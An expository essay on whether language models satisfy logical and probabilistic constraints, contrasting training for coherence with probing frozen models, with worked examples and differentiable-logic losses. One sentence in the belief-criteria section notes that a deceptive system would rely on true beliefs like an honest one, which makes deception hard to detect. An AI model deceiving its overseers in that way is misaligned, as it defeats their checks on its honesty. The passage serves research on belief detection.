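# Training a model to obey logic versus finding logical structure in a pretrained model

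## Logical constraints, pretrained networks and probes

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how text continues from a very large body of text. It can answer a factual question correctly and still answer a closely related one inconsistently. For example, it may give a high probability to a statement and a fairly high one to the same statement with "not" in it, a combination that logic rules out. Some researchers respond to such failures by teaching, which means training the network further until its answers obey the logical rule. Others respond by discovery, which means leaving the network unchanged and examining whether its answers or inner workings already obey the rule. Both kinds of work often use the same formulas, so it is easy to mistake a result of one for a result of the other.

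### The four connectives

Classical logic gives every statement one of two values, true (1) or false (0). Connectives build new statements from existing ones, and a truth table lists the new statement's value for every combination of the original statements' values.

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
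| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The technical names, from left to right, are negation, conjunction, disjunction and implication. "A or B" is also true when both statements are true. "If A then B" is false only in the second row, so it is true whenever A is false, whatever B is about. People don't normally use "if" this way. Entailment is a stronger relation than implication. A entails B when no possible case makes A true and B false. For example, "Paris is in France and the Seine flows through Paris" entails "Paris is in France", but not the reverse.

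Language models mostly deal in probabilities, so the rules are needed in that form too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives three axioms. No probability is negative. A statement that logic alone makes true has probability 1. And when two statements cannot both be true, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of their probabilities. True and false survive as the endpoints 1 and 0. The rules for the connectives follow in a line or two each:

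- Negation: P(not A) = 1 − P(A). "A or not A" is true by logic alone, and its two halves exclude each other, so their probabilities sum to 1.
- Disjunction: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). Adding P(A) and P(B) counts the cases where both are true twice, and the last term takes one count away.
- Entailment: if A entails B, then P(A) is at most P(B). A and "not B" cannot both be true, so P(A) + P(not B) is at most 1.
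- Conjunction: P(A and B) lies between max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) and min(P(A), P(B)). The upper limit holds because "A and B" entails each of its parts. The lower limit comes from the disjunction rule, since P(A or B) cannot exceed 1.

The conjunction rule gives a range because the probabilities of two statements do not determine the probability that both are true. Suppose A and B each have probability 0.5, and A is "this coin lands heads". The probability of "A and B" is 0.5 if B is the same statement, 0 if B is "this coin lands tails", and 0.25 if B is about a second, unrelated coin.

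The implication "if A then B" fails only where A is true and B is false, so its probability is 1 − P(A and not B). Entailment is the special case where logic forces this probability to be 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a general theorem that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion (1 minus its probability) cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. So if P(A) = 0.9 and P(if A then B) = 0.9, then P(B) must be at least 0.8.

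A logical constraint is any condition of this kind on a set of truth values or probabilities. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) defines a set of probabilities as coherent when a single probability distribution fits all of them.

### Weights, layers and activations

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A present-day language model has billions of them. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights, runs the network on an enormous collection of text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly so that the network gives more probability to whatever came next in the text. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, more specific dataset, for example to make the network follow instructions.

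The line between pretraining and fine-tuning is partly a matter of labelling. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) notes that a developer who trains a model in three stages may choose to call the first two pretraining and the last fine-tuning. A downloaded chat model is the product of every stage its developer ran, so a logical regularity that a researcher finds in it need not come from pretraining.

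The calculation runs in layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The results tend to become more abstract in deeper layers. In an image network, the first layers might detect edges and the deeper ones faces, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Training produces these patterns without anyone coding them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps in a language model. The model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors. The model uses the last layer's vectors to make its prediction.

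The vector at one layer for a given input is an activation, or representation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly examines Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 vectors. Researchers who study whole statements usually keep only the vector at the last token, often the full stop. Each position in these models can draw on the tokens before it but not those after it, so only the last position can reflect the entire sentence.

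A model's weights stay the same from one input sentence to the next, while its activations depend on both the model and the sentence. A frozen model is a trained network whose weights the researcher does not change during the study, though it still computes new activations for each input.

None of this yet supplies a P(A). A language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and probable text is not necessarily true. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives an example. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B rates France as the most likely country, which would make the sentence false. Truth and the log probability of the text had a correlation of 0.85 across the paper's full set of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", but −0.63 across the negated versions.

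To get a probability that a statement is true, a researcher has to ask the model for one. One way is to ask "Is it true that Paris is in France?" and read the probability of "yes" as the next token. Another is to have the model write the probability as a number. Li, He and Li (2026) caution in *Beyond Calibration* that a language model has no single probability for an answer, and that these two methods can disagree.

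### The linear probe

A probe skips the model's answer and reads a property from its activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear version for image networks and compared it to a thermometer: one can place probes at many points in a network, and taking the measurement never influences the network. For a yes-or-no property such as truth, the formula is

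p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, which the frozen model supplies, and w is a list of numbers of the same length. To compute w·h, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The number b shifts this total up or down. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any total to a number between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) = 0.5, σ(2.2) is about 0.9 and σ(−2.2) is about 0.1. The result p is the probe's probability that the statement is true.

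The researcher fits only w and b. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these are 4,097 numbers, while the model's roughly eight billion weights stay fixed. (Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average activation and then omit b, which leaves 4,096.) Fitting requires statements with known labels and a loss, a number that measures how badly the probe does. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the usual loss, which is −log p for an example labeled 1 and −log(1 − p) for one labeled 0, averaged over the examples, plus a penalty on large values in w. With natural logarithms, a probe that gives a true statement a p of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on it, and one that gives it 0.4 has a loss of about 0.92.

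Researchers then score the probe on held-out examples, which were not used to fit it, because a probe with thousands of adjustable numbers may match its training labels without capturing any general pattern. The experiments in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) use held-out examples in this way. Alain and Bengio warn that measurements from a probe that only matches its training labels would be meaningless.

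The vector w is a direction in activation space. Moving h along w raises p, and moving h at right angles to w does not change p. When the probe separates true statements from false ones, w is a truth direction.

The negation constraint requires a probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation to sum to 1. Because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), this happens exactly when w·h + b for the negation is the negative of its value for the statement. The formula doesn't guarantee this, since it depends on the activations the model computes for the two sentences and on the fitted w and b.

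### Paris and the Seine

Let A be "Paris is in France" and B "The Seine flows through Paris". Suppose that a model, or a probe on it, gives

P(A) = 0.9, P(not A) = 0.4, P(B) = 0.8, P(A and B) = 0.85.

| Constraint | Requirement | Actual value | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 too high |
| Conjunction, lower limit | P(A and B) at least 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7 | 0.85 | none |
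| Conjunction, upper limit | P(A and B) at most min(0.9, 0.8) = 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.05 too high |

The probability of "A and B" should lie between 0.7 and 0.8, but it is 0.85. This also violates entailment, since "A and B" entails B and so should not be more probable than B, which has 0.8. There is no value for "A or B", so we can't check the disjunction rule, but we can use it to compute the missing value as 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.85 = 0.85. This violates entailment too, because A entails "A or B" but has a higher probability, 0.9. The difference is 0.05, the same amount by which the probability of "A and B" exceeds that of B.

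Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 makes all of this disappear. A, B and "A and B" become true and "not A" becomes false. These answers are all correct and agree with the truth table, so the four probabilities would get full marks on a test that only counts right answers.

The constraints also don't show which number is wrong. If the 0.4 is reliable, P(A) should be 0.6, the upper limit on the conjunction drops to 0.6, and 0.85 is too high by 0.25 instead of 0.05.

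Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence with a single number by treating probabilities as betting prices. At the prices above, someone could sell one ticket that pays 1 if Paris is in France and another that pays 1 if it is not. The seller takes in 1.3, pays out 1 either way, and keeps 0.3, or 0.15 per ticket. No combination of bets on these four numbers guarantees a larger profit per unit staked. The same figure is the smallest maximum change that makes the numbers coherent. Setting P(A) to 0.75, P(not A) to 0.25 and P(A and B) to 0.75 achieves this without moving any number by more than 0.15.

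The four probabilities are invented, but violations of this size do occur. When Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models for probabilities about stock returns, the average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to about 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2. These figures are only loosely comparable with 0.15, because the measure depends on which questions are asked. Li and colleagues tested negation alone by asking Qwen3.8-27B 480 pairs of questions about whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not. With next-token probabilities, the sum of the two answers differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, almost exactly the Paris figure, though the sums were mostly below 1 rather than above it. When the model wrote out its probabilities, the average difference was 0.122.

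One way to respond to numbers like these is to train the model further with a penalty that grows with the violation, until P(A) and P(not A) sum to 1 and the conjunction falls within its limits. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 would satisfy the negation constraint, and so would 0.6 and 0.4. The other is to leave the weights alone and study the model as it is. This means asking whether the excess of 0.4 reflects something general about how the model processes the word "not", whether the same excess appears for other cities and rivers, and, if the numbers came from a probe, whether the problem is in the activations or in w and b.

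## What it means for a model to satisfy a logical constraint

The four probabilities for Paris and the Seine could have been a model's answers or the output of a probe on its activations. A constraint can hold for one and fail for the other. It can also hold or fail in the calculation that leads from the sentence to the answer. The claim that a model satisfies the negation constraint is therefore incomplete without specifying whether the constraint holds in the answers, the probe's output or the calculation.

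### Answers, decoded values and computation

A model satisfies a logical constraint in its answers if the probabilities it gives meet the constraint. It satisfies the constraint in its decoded values if the numbers a probe reads from its activations meet it. It satisfies the constraint in its computation if the steps that produce the answer apply the constraint. For example, given "Paris is not in France", the network might compute an internal value v for "Paris is in France", then turn v into 1 − v in a later step. If the network works this way, intervening to change v should change the answer to match the new 1 − v.

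A short program can make a model's answers coherent without changing the network. For example, it could replace the model's 0.9 and 0.4 for Paris with 0.75 and 0.25 before showing them to the user. Some real systems work this way. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes BeliefBank, which stores a model's answers and uses a solver (a program that searches for consistent combinations) to flip the ones that clash with the rest. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a single-author paper without external peer review, Dragonevskiy (2026) moved a model's raw probabilities to the nearest coherent values. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases.

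The way researchers read the answers can produce a similar effect. They often take the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token and divide each by their sum, so the results add up to 1 for any network, even one with random weights. The negation constraint is different because it compares the probability of "yes" for a sentence with the probability of "yes" for its negation.

Decoded values can also be coherent when the model's answers are not. For example, fine-tuning could make a model answer "yes" to every question with probability 0.99 but leave its middle layers unchanged. The probabilities of "yes" for "Is Paris in France?" and "Is Paris not in France?" would then sum to 1.98 instead of 1. A probe on a middle layer might still give 0.95 and 0.05, but the last layers don't use those values.

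In the third case, only the computation obeys the constraint. Suppose a network stores truth in two entries of an activation, with equal signs for true, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and opposite signs for false, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the true points from the false ones, so a linear probe classifies at most three of the four correctly. A later layer can still recover the truth value by multiplying the two entries, and the network can negate a statement by flipping the sign of one entry. If a final step then adds 0.2 to every "yes" probability, a statement and its negation that would have received 0.7 and 0.3 receive 0.9 and 0.5, which sum to 1.4. The network still computes negation correctly, but its answers violate the constraint and a linear probe cannot reliably recover the truth values. A more flexible probe would recover them, so any result about decoded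 values also depends on the decoder.

Whether a model's answers satisfy a constraint can depend on how the questions are asked. Dragonevskiy tested four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in a Russian yes-or-no format and an English true-or-false format. Within a format, the profit a bettor could guarantee from inconsistencies in a model's answers had a median of at most 0.024 over several kinds of constraint, although some models did much worse on negation alone. Between the two formats, bets on the same statement earned 0.021 to 0.151 on average.

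A theorem in the same paper shows that pretraining can cause this without any failure of learning. Suppose two authors each write half of the training text. One asserts A and writes formally 80% of the time, while the other denies A and writes formally 20% of the time. A network that predicts this text perfectly gives A a probability of 0.8 after formal text and 0.2 after informal text. Within each style, P(A) and P(not A) sum to 1. But P(A) from a formal question and P(not A) from an informal one sum to 1.6, and more data of the same kind would not change that. *Are language models rational?* (2024) questions more broadly why anyone should require coherence of models that learn from incoherent text.

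### Coherent but wrong

A model that gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.1 and its negation 0.9 satisfies the negation constraint exactly, because the two sum to 1. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by 150% is coherent. Dragonevskiy gives the example of a coherent flat-earther, against whom no combination of bets based on logic alone can guarantee a profit.

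A model's answers can satisfy logical constraints and still be wrong, because the constraints only relate statements to each other. Ten logically independent statements allow 2^10 = 1,024 consistent sets of true-or-false answers, and only one of those sets is entirely correct.

A model that answered every question correctly would be coherent, since truths cannot contradict each other. A model that gets some answers wrong can be inconsistent. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested BERT, an early language model, after fine-tuning it to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. It scored about 90% on a standard test. In some sentence triples, it judged that the first sentence entailed the second and the second contradicted the third. Those judgments imply that the first contradicts the third, but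 in about 46% of these triples BERT did not judge that it did.

In practice, more coherent models tend to be more accurate. Across the fifteen models in Andrews and Sarkar's stock-return test, the rankings by coherence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) scored the two separately on a reasoning dataset, and Claude-1.2 came first on both. Coherence may therefore be a useful hint about accuracy where nobody knows the answers yet, but a correlation across models can't rule out that a particular model is coherent but inaccurate.

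### Vacuous satisfaction

The least informative way to meet the negation constraint is to answer 0.5 to everything, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. This also meets the other constraints from the Paris example. The conjunction may lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the disjunction should be 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, and entailment only requires that the premise's probability be no higher than the conclusion's, which holds because both are 0.5.

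Adding one more statement shows that the policy is incoherent. "A and B" and "A and not B" exclude each other and together cover every case where A is true, so their probabilities must sum to P(A). At 0.5 each, they sum to 1 instead of 0.5. Andrews and Sarkar note that adding statements never lowers their measure of incoherence, so a larger test is at least as strict.

A model can pass the larger test without any information about geography. It could treat A and B as two independent fair coin flips, giving 0.5 to each, 0.25 to "A and B" and 0.75 to "A or B". Unlike a constant 0.5, these answers reflect the logical meaning of "and" and "or".

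With implications, the empty policy is to give every antecedent (the "if" part) a probability of 0. A model that never accepts A can't violate "if A then B". He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, show how training can lead to this. A common formula for the degree to which an implication holds is

I(x, y) = 1 − x + xy

where x is the model's value for the antecedent and y its value for the consequent. When x is 0, I is 1 whatever y is. Lowering x slightly raises I at a rate of 1 − y, and raising y slightly does so at a rate of x. Take the rule "if blue, then a circle" and an object that is neither, with x = 0.1 and y = 0.05. The pressure to make the object less blue is 0.95, and the pressure to make it more circular is 0.1.

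He and colleagues trained a small network on objects of four colours and four shapes, giving it the correct shapes and this one rule. The network predicted the colours correctly before this training, but afterwards it never predicted blue. Most of the objects were neither blue nor circular, and each of them had pushed the network a little further away from predicting blue.

Li, Gupta and colleagues report the share of all cases that violate a rule, and also the share among cases where the model accepts the rule's antecedent. Comparing the two shows how much a low violation rate depends on the model rarely accepting the antecedent. One of their rules was that if a sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. A version of BERT violated it in 18.6% of all pairs, but in 60.3% of the pairs where it had judged at least one direction a contradiction. The second figure should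 be reported with the number of cases it is based on, because it is zero divided by zero for a model that never accepts the antecedent.

Vacuous solutions also occur in language models. Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model four times with a penalty on incoherent answers. Violations of the negation constraint on new statements nearly disappeared, but two of the four runs collapsed. In one kind of collapse, the model gave every statement a probability of 0.5, and in the other it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

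A low violation score doesn't distinguish these cases, so a second number has to accompany it. Dragonevskiy uses 1 − H(p)/H(0.5), where H is the entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a probability. This is 0 for p = 0.5, about 0.53 for p = 0.9 and 1 for complete certainty. Before coherence training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored close to 1 almost everywhere, including on statements about fictional objects, where there was nothing to be certain about. SmolLM3-3B was far more certain about real things than fictional ones. This difference is a better sign than a score near 0 or 1, and it would be worth reporting alongside any figure for coherence.

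### The two claims

Let V(θ, D) be the average amount by which the answers of a network with weights θ violate a constraint on a set of cases D. The teaching claim is that training on a stated objective moved the weights from θ0 to θ1, and that

V(θ1, D_new) < V(θ0, D_new)

where D_new contains no case from the training. The objective usually has the form L_task + λV(θ, D_train), where L_task is the ordinary loss and λ sets how much the constraint counts. If the excess of 0.3 for Paris shrinks to 0.02 for cities that played no part in the training, the claim is true for those cities. It doesn't require the answers to be accurate, and it leaves open what changed inside the network. Crediting the logic term with the improvement takes a further comparison, with a network that had the same training without that term.

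When researchers look for logical structure in a pretrained model, they leave its weights fixed at θ0. A decoder g turns the activation h(s) for each statement s into a value v(s) = g(h(s)). The claim is that these values satisfy a constraint, even though researchers fitted g using neither that constraint nor the statements being tested, and that g is too simple to create the structure itself.

The decoder must be simple because a powerful one could do the logic on its own. Given activations that only identify the words in a sentence, a large network could look up the fact and reverse it whenever "not" appears. To see why a linear probe can't do this, let t be 1 if the sentence without "not" is true and −1 if it is false, and let n be 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise. If the activation only contains t and n as separate entries, the probe computes at + cn + b, where a, b and c are fixed.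 Adding "not" changes this total by c for true and false sentences alike, but correct answers require the total to fall for true sentences and rise for false ones. A linear probe that succeeds on both kinds of sentence therefore shows that the network had already combined "not" with the rest of the sentence.

The held-out condition excludes a different artefact, in which the values satisfy a constraint because they were fitted to it. If a researcher fits g with a penalty on |v(A) + v(not A) − 1|, low violations of negation show only that the fitting worked. Testing whether the same values also respect conjunction would be informative, because the penalty does not cover conjunction.

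Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) come close to this design in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They fitted two probes to each of twelve frozen models, one for statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" and another for conditional sentences of the form "Given x, P". Each probe gives the probabilities that a sentence is true, false or neither. They then checked whether the probabilities for x, P and the conditional could all come from a single joint distribution. One condition is that "Given x, P" must be no more likely to be true than P.

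At most 0.21% of the pairs met all the conditions exactly, but the median adjustment needed to meet them was small, at 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for medical facts and 0.062 for word definitions. This supports approximate coherence in the decoded values. It is weaker evidence of logical structure in the pretrained model than it looks, because the labels for training the conditional probe came from the same three-valued logic as the test, and the probe may have learned part of the agreement from them. The adjustments also grew when Dies and colleagues switched to a cruder probe.

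### Two networks with identical weights

Two networks could have exactly the same billions of weights even if a developer trained one on a logic loss and the other had only ordinary pretraining, though this would be an extremely unlikely coincidence.

Every input produces the same activations and answers in both networks. Any probe gives the same readings, and any change to the activations has the same effect. If the first network has a truth direction, so does the second, and if the first violates the conjunction rule for rivers, so does the second. Any claim about their present structure is true of both or of neither. However, the claim that the logic loss reduced a network's contradictions can be true only of the first.

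Examining a single set of weights can't establish that training taught a network to satisfy a constraint. That requires a record of the training, along with either the earlier weights or a comparison network. The record doesn't show how the finished network encodes anything, since many different sets of weights could have lowered the same loss. Whether the training taught the constraint makes no practical difference to someone who only wants to use the network, but it matters to someone deciding whether to apply the same training to another one.

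"Taught" describes a change between two sets of weights, while "encoded" describes one set, so a constraint can be only taught, only encoded, both, or neither. In the table, "encoded" means the discovery claim holds for the network as it is now.

| | Encoded | Not encoded |
|---|---|---|
| Taught | Training with a negation penalty reduces violations for new cities, and a linear probe reads opposite values for each statement and its negation. | A small network has no readable truth values. Training lowers its violations by making it answer 0.5 to everything. |
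| Not taught | A network has only learned to predict text, and a linear probe still reads opposite values for each statement and its negation. | A network has random weights. A solver could still make its answers coherent. |

In the top left cell, the structure may have arisen during the logic training, or it may have already existed at θ0 and the training only connected it to the answers. The second case is called elicitation. Applying the same probe to the earlier weights helps distinguish the two.

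### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Logical constraints play a large part in the debate over whether language models have beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, for calling something inside a model belief-like.

- Accuracy: the decoded values should mostly be right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well.
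- Coherence: the values should roughly obey logic and probability, survive rephrasing, and extend to compound statements. A method that works for "Paris is in France" should also work for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same decoding method should work across subjects. If truth pointed one way in activation space for cities and the opposite way for numbers, the representation would fail this test.
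- Use: the model should rely on the representation in producing its output. In their illustration, a researcher pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends a newspaper for a walk in the rain, this is evidence of use.

Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for coherence. First, decision theory and formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief) define degrees of belief over whole systems of statements and normally require them to obey the probability axioms. Second, if a measurement method finds strong belief in "Paris is in France", one should be able to infer strong disbelief in the negation, and the order of two statements joined by "and" should make no difference. Third, coherence lets one treat the model as having a single view of the world. If two ways of saying that seven is larger than two received very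 different values, there would be no good answer to what the model believes.

They also argue that coherence alone is too weak, because properties other than belief have the same structure. Their examples are being true in some other possible world, being what most Westerners believe, and being both true and easy to verify. A probe could track any of these and still look coherent. This is a particular worry for contrast-consistent search, which fits a probe to coherence conditions.

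A richer set of constraints could rule out two of the three examples. Majority opinion can break the conjunction rule, since 60% of people may believe A and 60% may believe B while only 20% believe both. "True and easy to verify" breaks the negation rule for any fact that is hard to verify, because neither the statement nor its negation has the property. Truth in another possible world satisfies every logical constraint exactly, so adding more of them would not rule it out.

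Accuracy rules out most coherent descriptions of worlds other than ours, but researchers can only check it on settled questions. A description that matches our world on everything in the test set but differs on tomorrow's share prices would pass on both accuracy and coherence. The use criterion adds the requirement that the model's output depend on the representation, but it is the hardest criterion to test. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that a deceptive system would rely on true beliefs as much as an honest one, so researchers can't test for use simply by looking for more truthful answers.

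### Belief without an internal representation

Some philosophers would judge what a model believes without looking inside it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) orders theories of belief by how much internal structure they require. Dispositionalists, who require little, hold that believing something means having the right tendencies to act and respond. Interpretationists attribute beliefs to a system when doing so predicts its actions well enough. Representationalists require the most internal structure.

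Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned the interpretationist idea into an experiment. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then inferred a single number z between 0 and 1 from some of the outputs and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, the prediction was

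logit P(yes) = α + β logit(z)

where logit(z) = log(z/(1 − z)), and α and β are fitted numbers for each question. For the most capable models, z explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the remaining outputs. Weaker models did much worse.

This is evidence of a stable pattern in the answers, but it is a different standard from the probability axioms. Because α and β can vary by question, z could predict a model's bets well even if those bets didn't match its stated probabilities. The experiment does bear on a second objection in *Are language models rational?*, that a model's probabilities attach to words and so don't measure how strongly it believes anything. Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities that capable models state in words are fairly good measures of z.

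Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many accounts of belief require no internal representation. They look inside models for evidence because models can't collect on a bet, their behaviour is limited, and their activations are completely open to inspection. They made the point about limited behaviour in 2024, and it looks weaker after an experiment that predicts decisions across 16 kinds of prompt. The disagreement still matters when a solver corrects a network's answers. An interpretationist could attribute more coherent beliefs to the whole system than to the network alone, but Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria apply to the network's representations, which the solver doesn't change.

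## Training a network to satisfy logical constraints

Networks learn by gradient descent. A training program computes the loss and its gradient, which is the set of rates at which the loss changes as each weight increases. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Gradient descent can't train a network on a truth table. In the Paris example, 0.9 and 0.4 round to true and false, which satisfies the negation constraint. Moving either number by 0.01 doesn't change the rounded values, so the gradient is zero and training would never correct the sum, which is 0.3 too high.

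A differentiable logic replaces the truth table with arithmetic. Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, define it as a language for writing constraints plus a function that translates each constraint into a loss. Training then goes as follows:

1. The researcher writes the constraint as a formula, such as "exactly one of A and not-A is true".
2. The network supplies a number p for each statement in the formula.
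3. The translation combines these numbers into a single number L that measures the violation.
4. The program multiplies L by a weight λ and adds it to the ordinary loss.
5. For each network weight θ, the program computes the effect of θ on every p and the effect of every p on L, multiplies the two and adds up the results. It then moves θ a small step against the total.

The methods below differ mainly in step 3.

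### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, treat the network's outputs as the probabilities of independent coin flips. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the flips satisfy the formula:

L = −ln Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pᵢ)

The sum covers every combination of truth values that satisfies the formula. In each combination, the first product covers the true statements and the second covers the false ones. For "exactly one of A and not-A", with outputs of 0.9 and 0.4, there are four possible combinations of truth values.

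| A | not-A | Probability | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | no |

The probabilities of the rows that satisfy the constraint add up to 0.58, so the loss is −ln 0.58, or about 0.54. Raising P(A) would lower the loss at a rate of 0.34, and lowering P(not A) would lower it at a rate of 1.38. Training therefore mainly reduces P(not A), which is currently 0.4.

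This loss penalises uncertainty even when the probabilities are coherent. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 satisfy the negation constraint exactly, but their semantic loss is 0.65, higher than the loss for the incoherent 0.9 and 0.4. Two independent flips with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 fail to produce exactly one "true" 48% of the time. The loss reaches zero only at 1 and 0, or at 0 and 1. Answering 0.5 to everything satisfies the constraint without giving any information, and semantic loss penalises this with a loss of 0.69, but it also penalises uncertainty that is justified.

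The formula doesn't determine which of the two statements should be true. A network that gives "Paris is in France" 0.1 and its negation 0.6 has the same loss of 0.54, and gradient descent on this term alone would move these values to 0 and 1. The network has to learn which statement is true from labelled examples or another source of facts.

Xu and colleagues prove that semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a short list of axioms. One axiom is that a stricter constraint never has a lower loss, so logically equivalent formulas always have the same loss. Semantic loss can require a lot of computation, because n statements have 2ⁿ combinations of truth values, over a million for n = 20. Simple constraints such as "exactly one" have shortcuts, but complicated ones need specialised automated reasoning.

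In their best-known experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with labels for only 100 images. For the rest, the semantic loss enforced only the constraint that each image shows exactly one of the ten digits. This raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. With labels for every image, accuracy was 99.34% without the semantic loss and 99.36% with it, so the constraint helped only when labels were scarce.

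Much of that gain may have little to do with logic. A network trained with a different penalty, which simply discourages uncertain predictions, reached 96.3% with the same 100 labels and so achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement. In other settings, though, constraints can replace direct supervision. *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022), a survey, describes earlier work in which networks learned to detect objects from constraints on their outputs alone.

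### DL2

Some constraints are easier to write as comparisons between numbers. Fischer, Balunovic and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, built a system for these, in which a loss of 0 means true and any positive loss means false to some degree. *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) gives its main rules:

- "x is at most y" becomes max(x − y, 0), the amount by which x is too large.
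- "And" becomes addition, so both losses must be zero.
- "Or" becomes multiplication, so one zero is enough.
- "Not" reverses the comparison: "not (x ≤ y)" becomes "y < x".
- "If A then B" becomes "not A, or B".

DL2 can express the probability rules directly. The equation P(A) + P(not A) = 1 is two comparisons joined by "and". When P(A) is 0.9 and P(not A) is 0.4, its loss is 0.3 + 0 = 0.3. The rule that "A and B" is no more probable than B adds 0.85 − 0.8 = 0.05. The other limits from the Paris example hold, so the total loss is the sum of these two violations, 0.35.

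For the negation rule alone, the gradient pushes equally on both probabilities. With no other influence, they would stop at 0.75 and 0.25, the same values as in Andrews and Sarkar's smallest coherent correction. However, 0.5 and 0.5 also have zero loss. Excluding that answer requires an extra rule, such as one requiring P(A) to be at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. At P(A) = 0.6, this rule has a loss of (0.9 − 0.6) × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.15.

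The "not" rule works only because every basic statement is a comparison. Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification*. Only 0 counts as true and any value above 0 counts as false, so no simple operation swaps them.

Fischer and colleagues also use DL2's translation to query a trained network. A query keeps the weights fixed and searches for inputs that satisfy a set of conditions, such as inputs on which the network breaks a rule.

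### Real Logic

*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) uses Real Logic, a fuzzy logic that gives every statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and computes the truth of a compound statement from the degrees of truth of its parts. Training maximises the truth of a whole set of formulas. The table compares the recommended version of Real Logic with semantic loss and DL2. Here a and b are the network's values for A and B. In the DL2 column, A and B are comparisons with losses ℓ(A) and ℓ(B).

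| | Semantic loss (minimise) | DL2 (minimise) | Real Logic (maximise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| not A | −ln(1 − a) | loss of the reversed comparison | 1 − a |
| A and B | −ln(ab) | ℓ(A) + ℓ(B) | ab |
| A or B | −ln(a + b − ab) | ℓ(A) × ℓ(B) | a + b − ab |
| if A then B | −ln(1 − a + ab) | ℓ(not A) × ℓ(B) | 1 − a + ab |

For these short formulas, semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the Real Logic value. The two differ when a statement occurs more than once in a formula. If A has the value 0.9 and not-A has 0.4, "exactly one of A and not-A" has a Real Logic value of 0.94 × 0.64 = 0.60 when written as "at least one, and not both", but 0.56 when written as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Semantic loss uses 0.58 for both. Xu and colleagues object to fuzzy logic because the result depends on how the constraint is worded.

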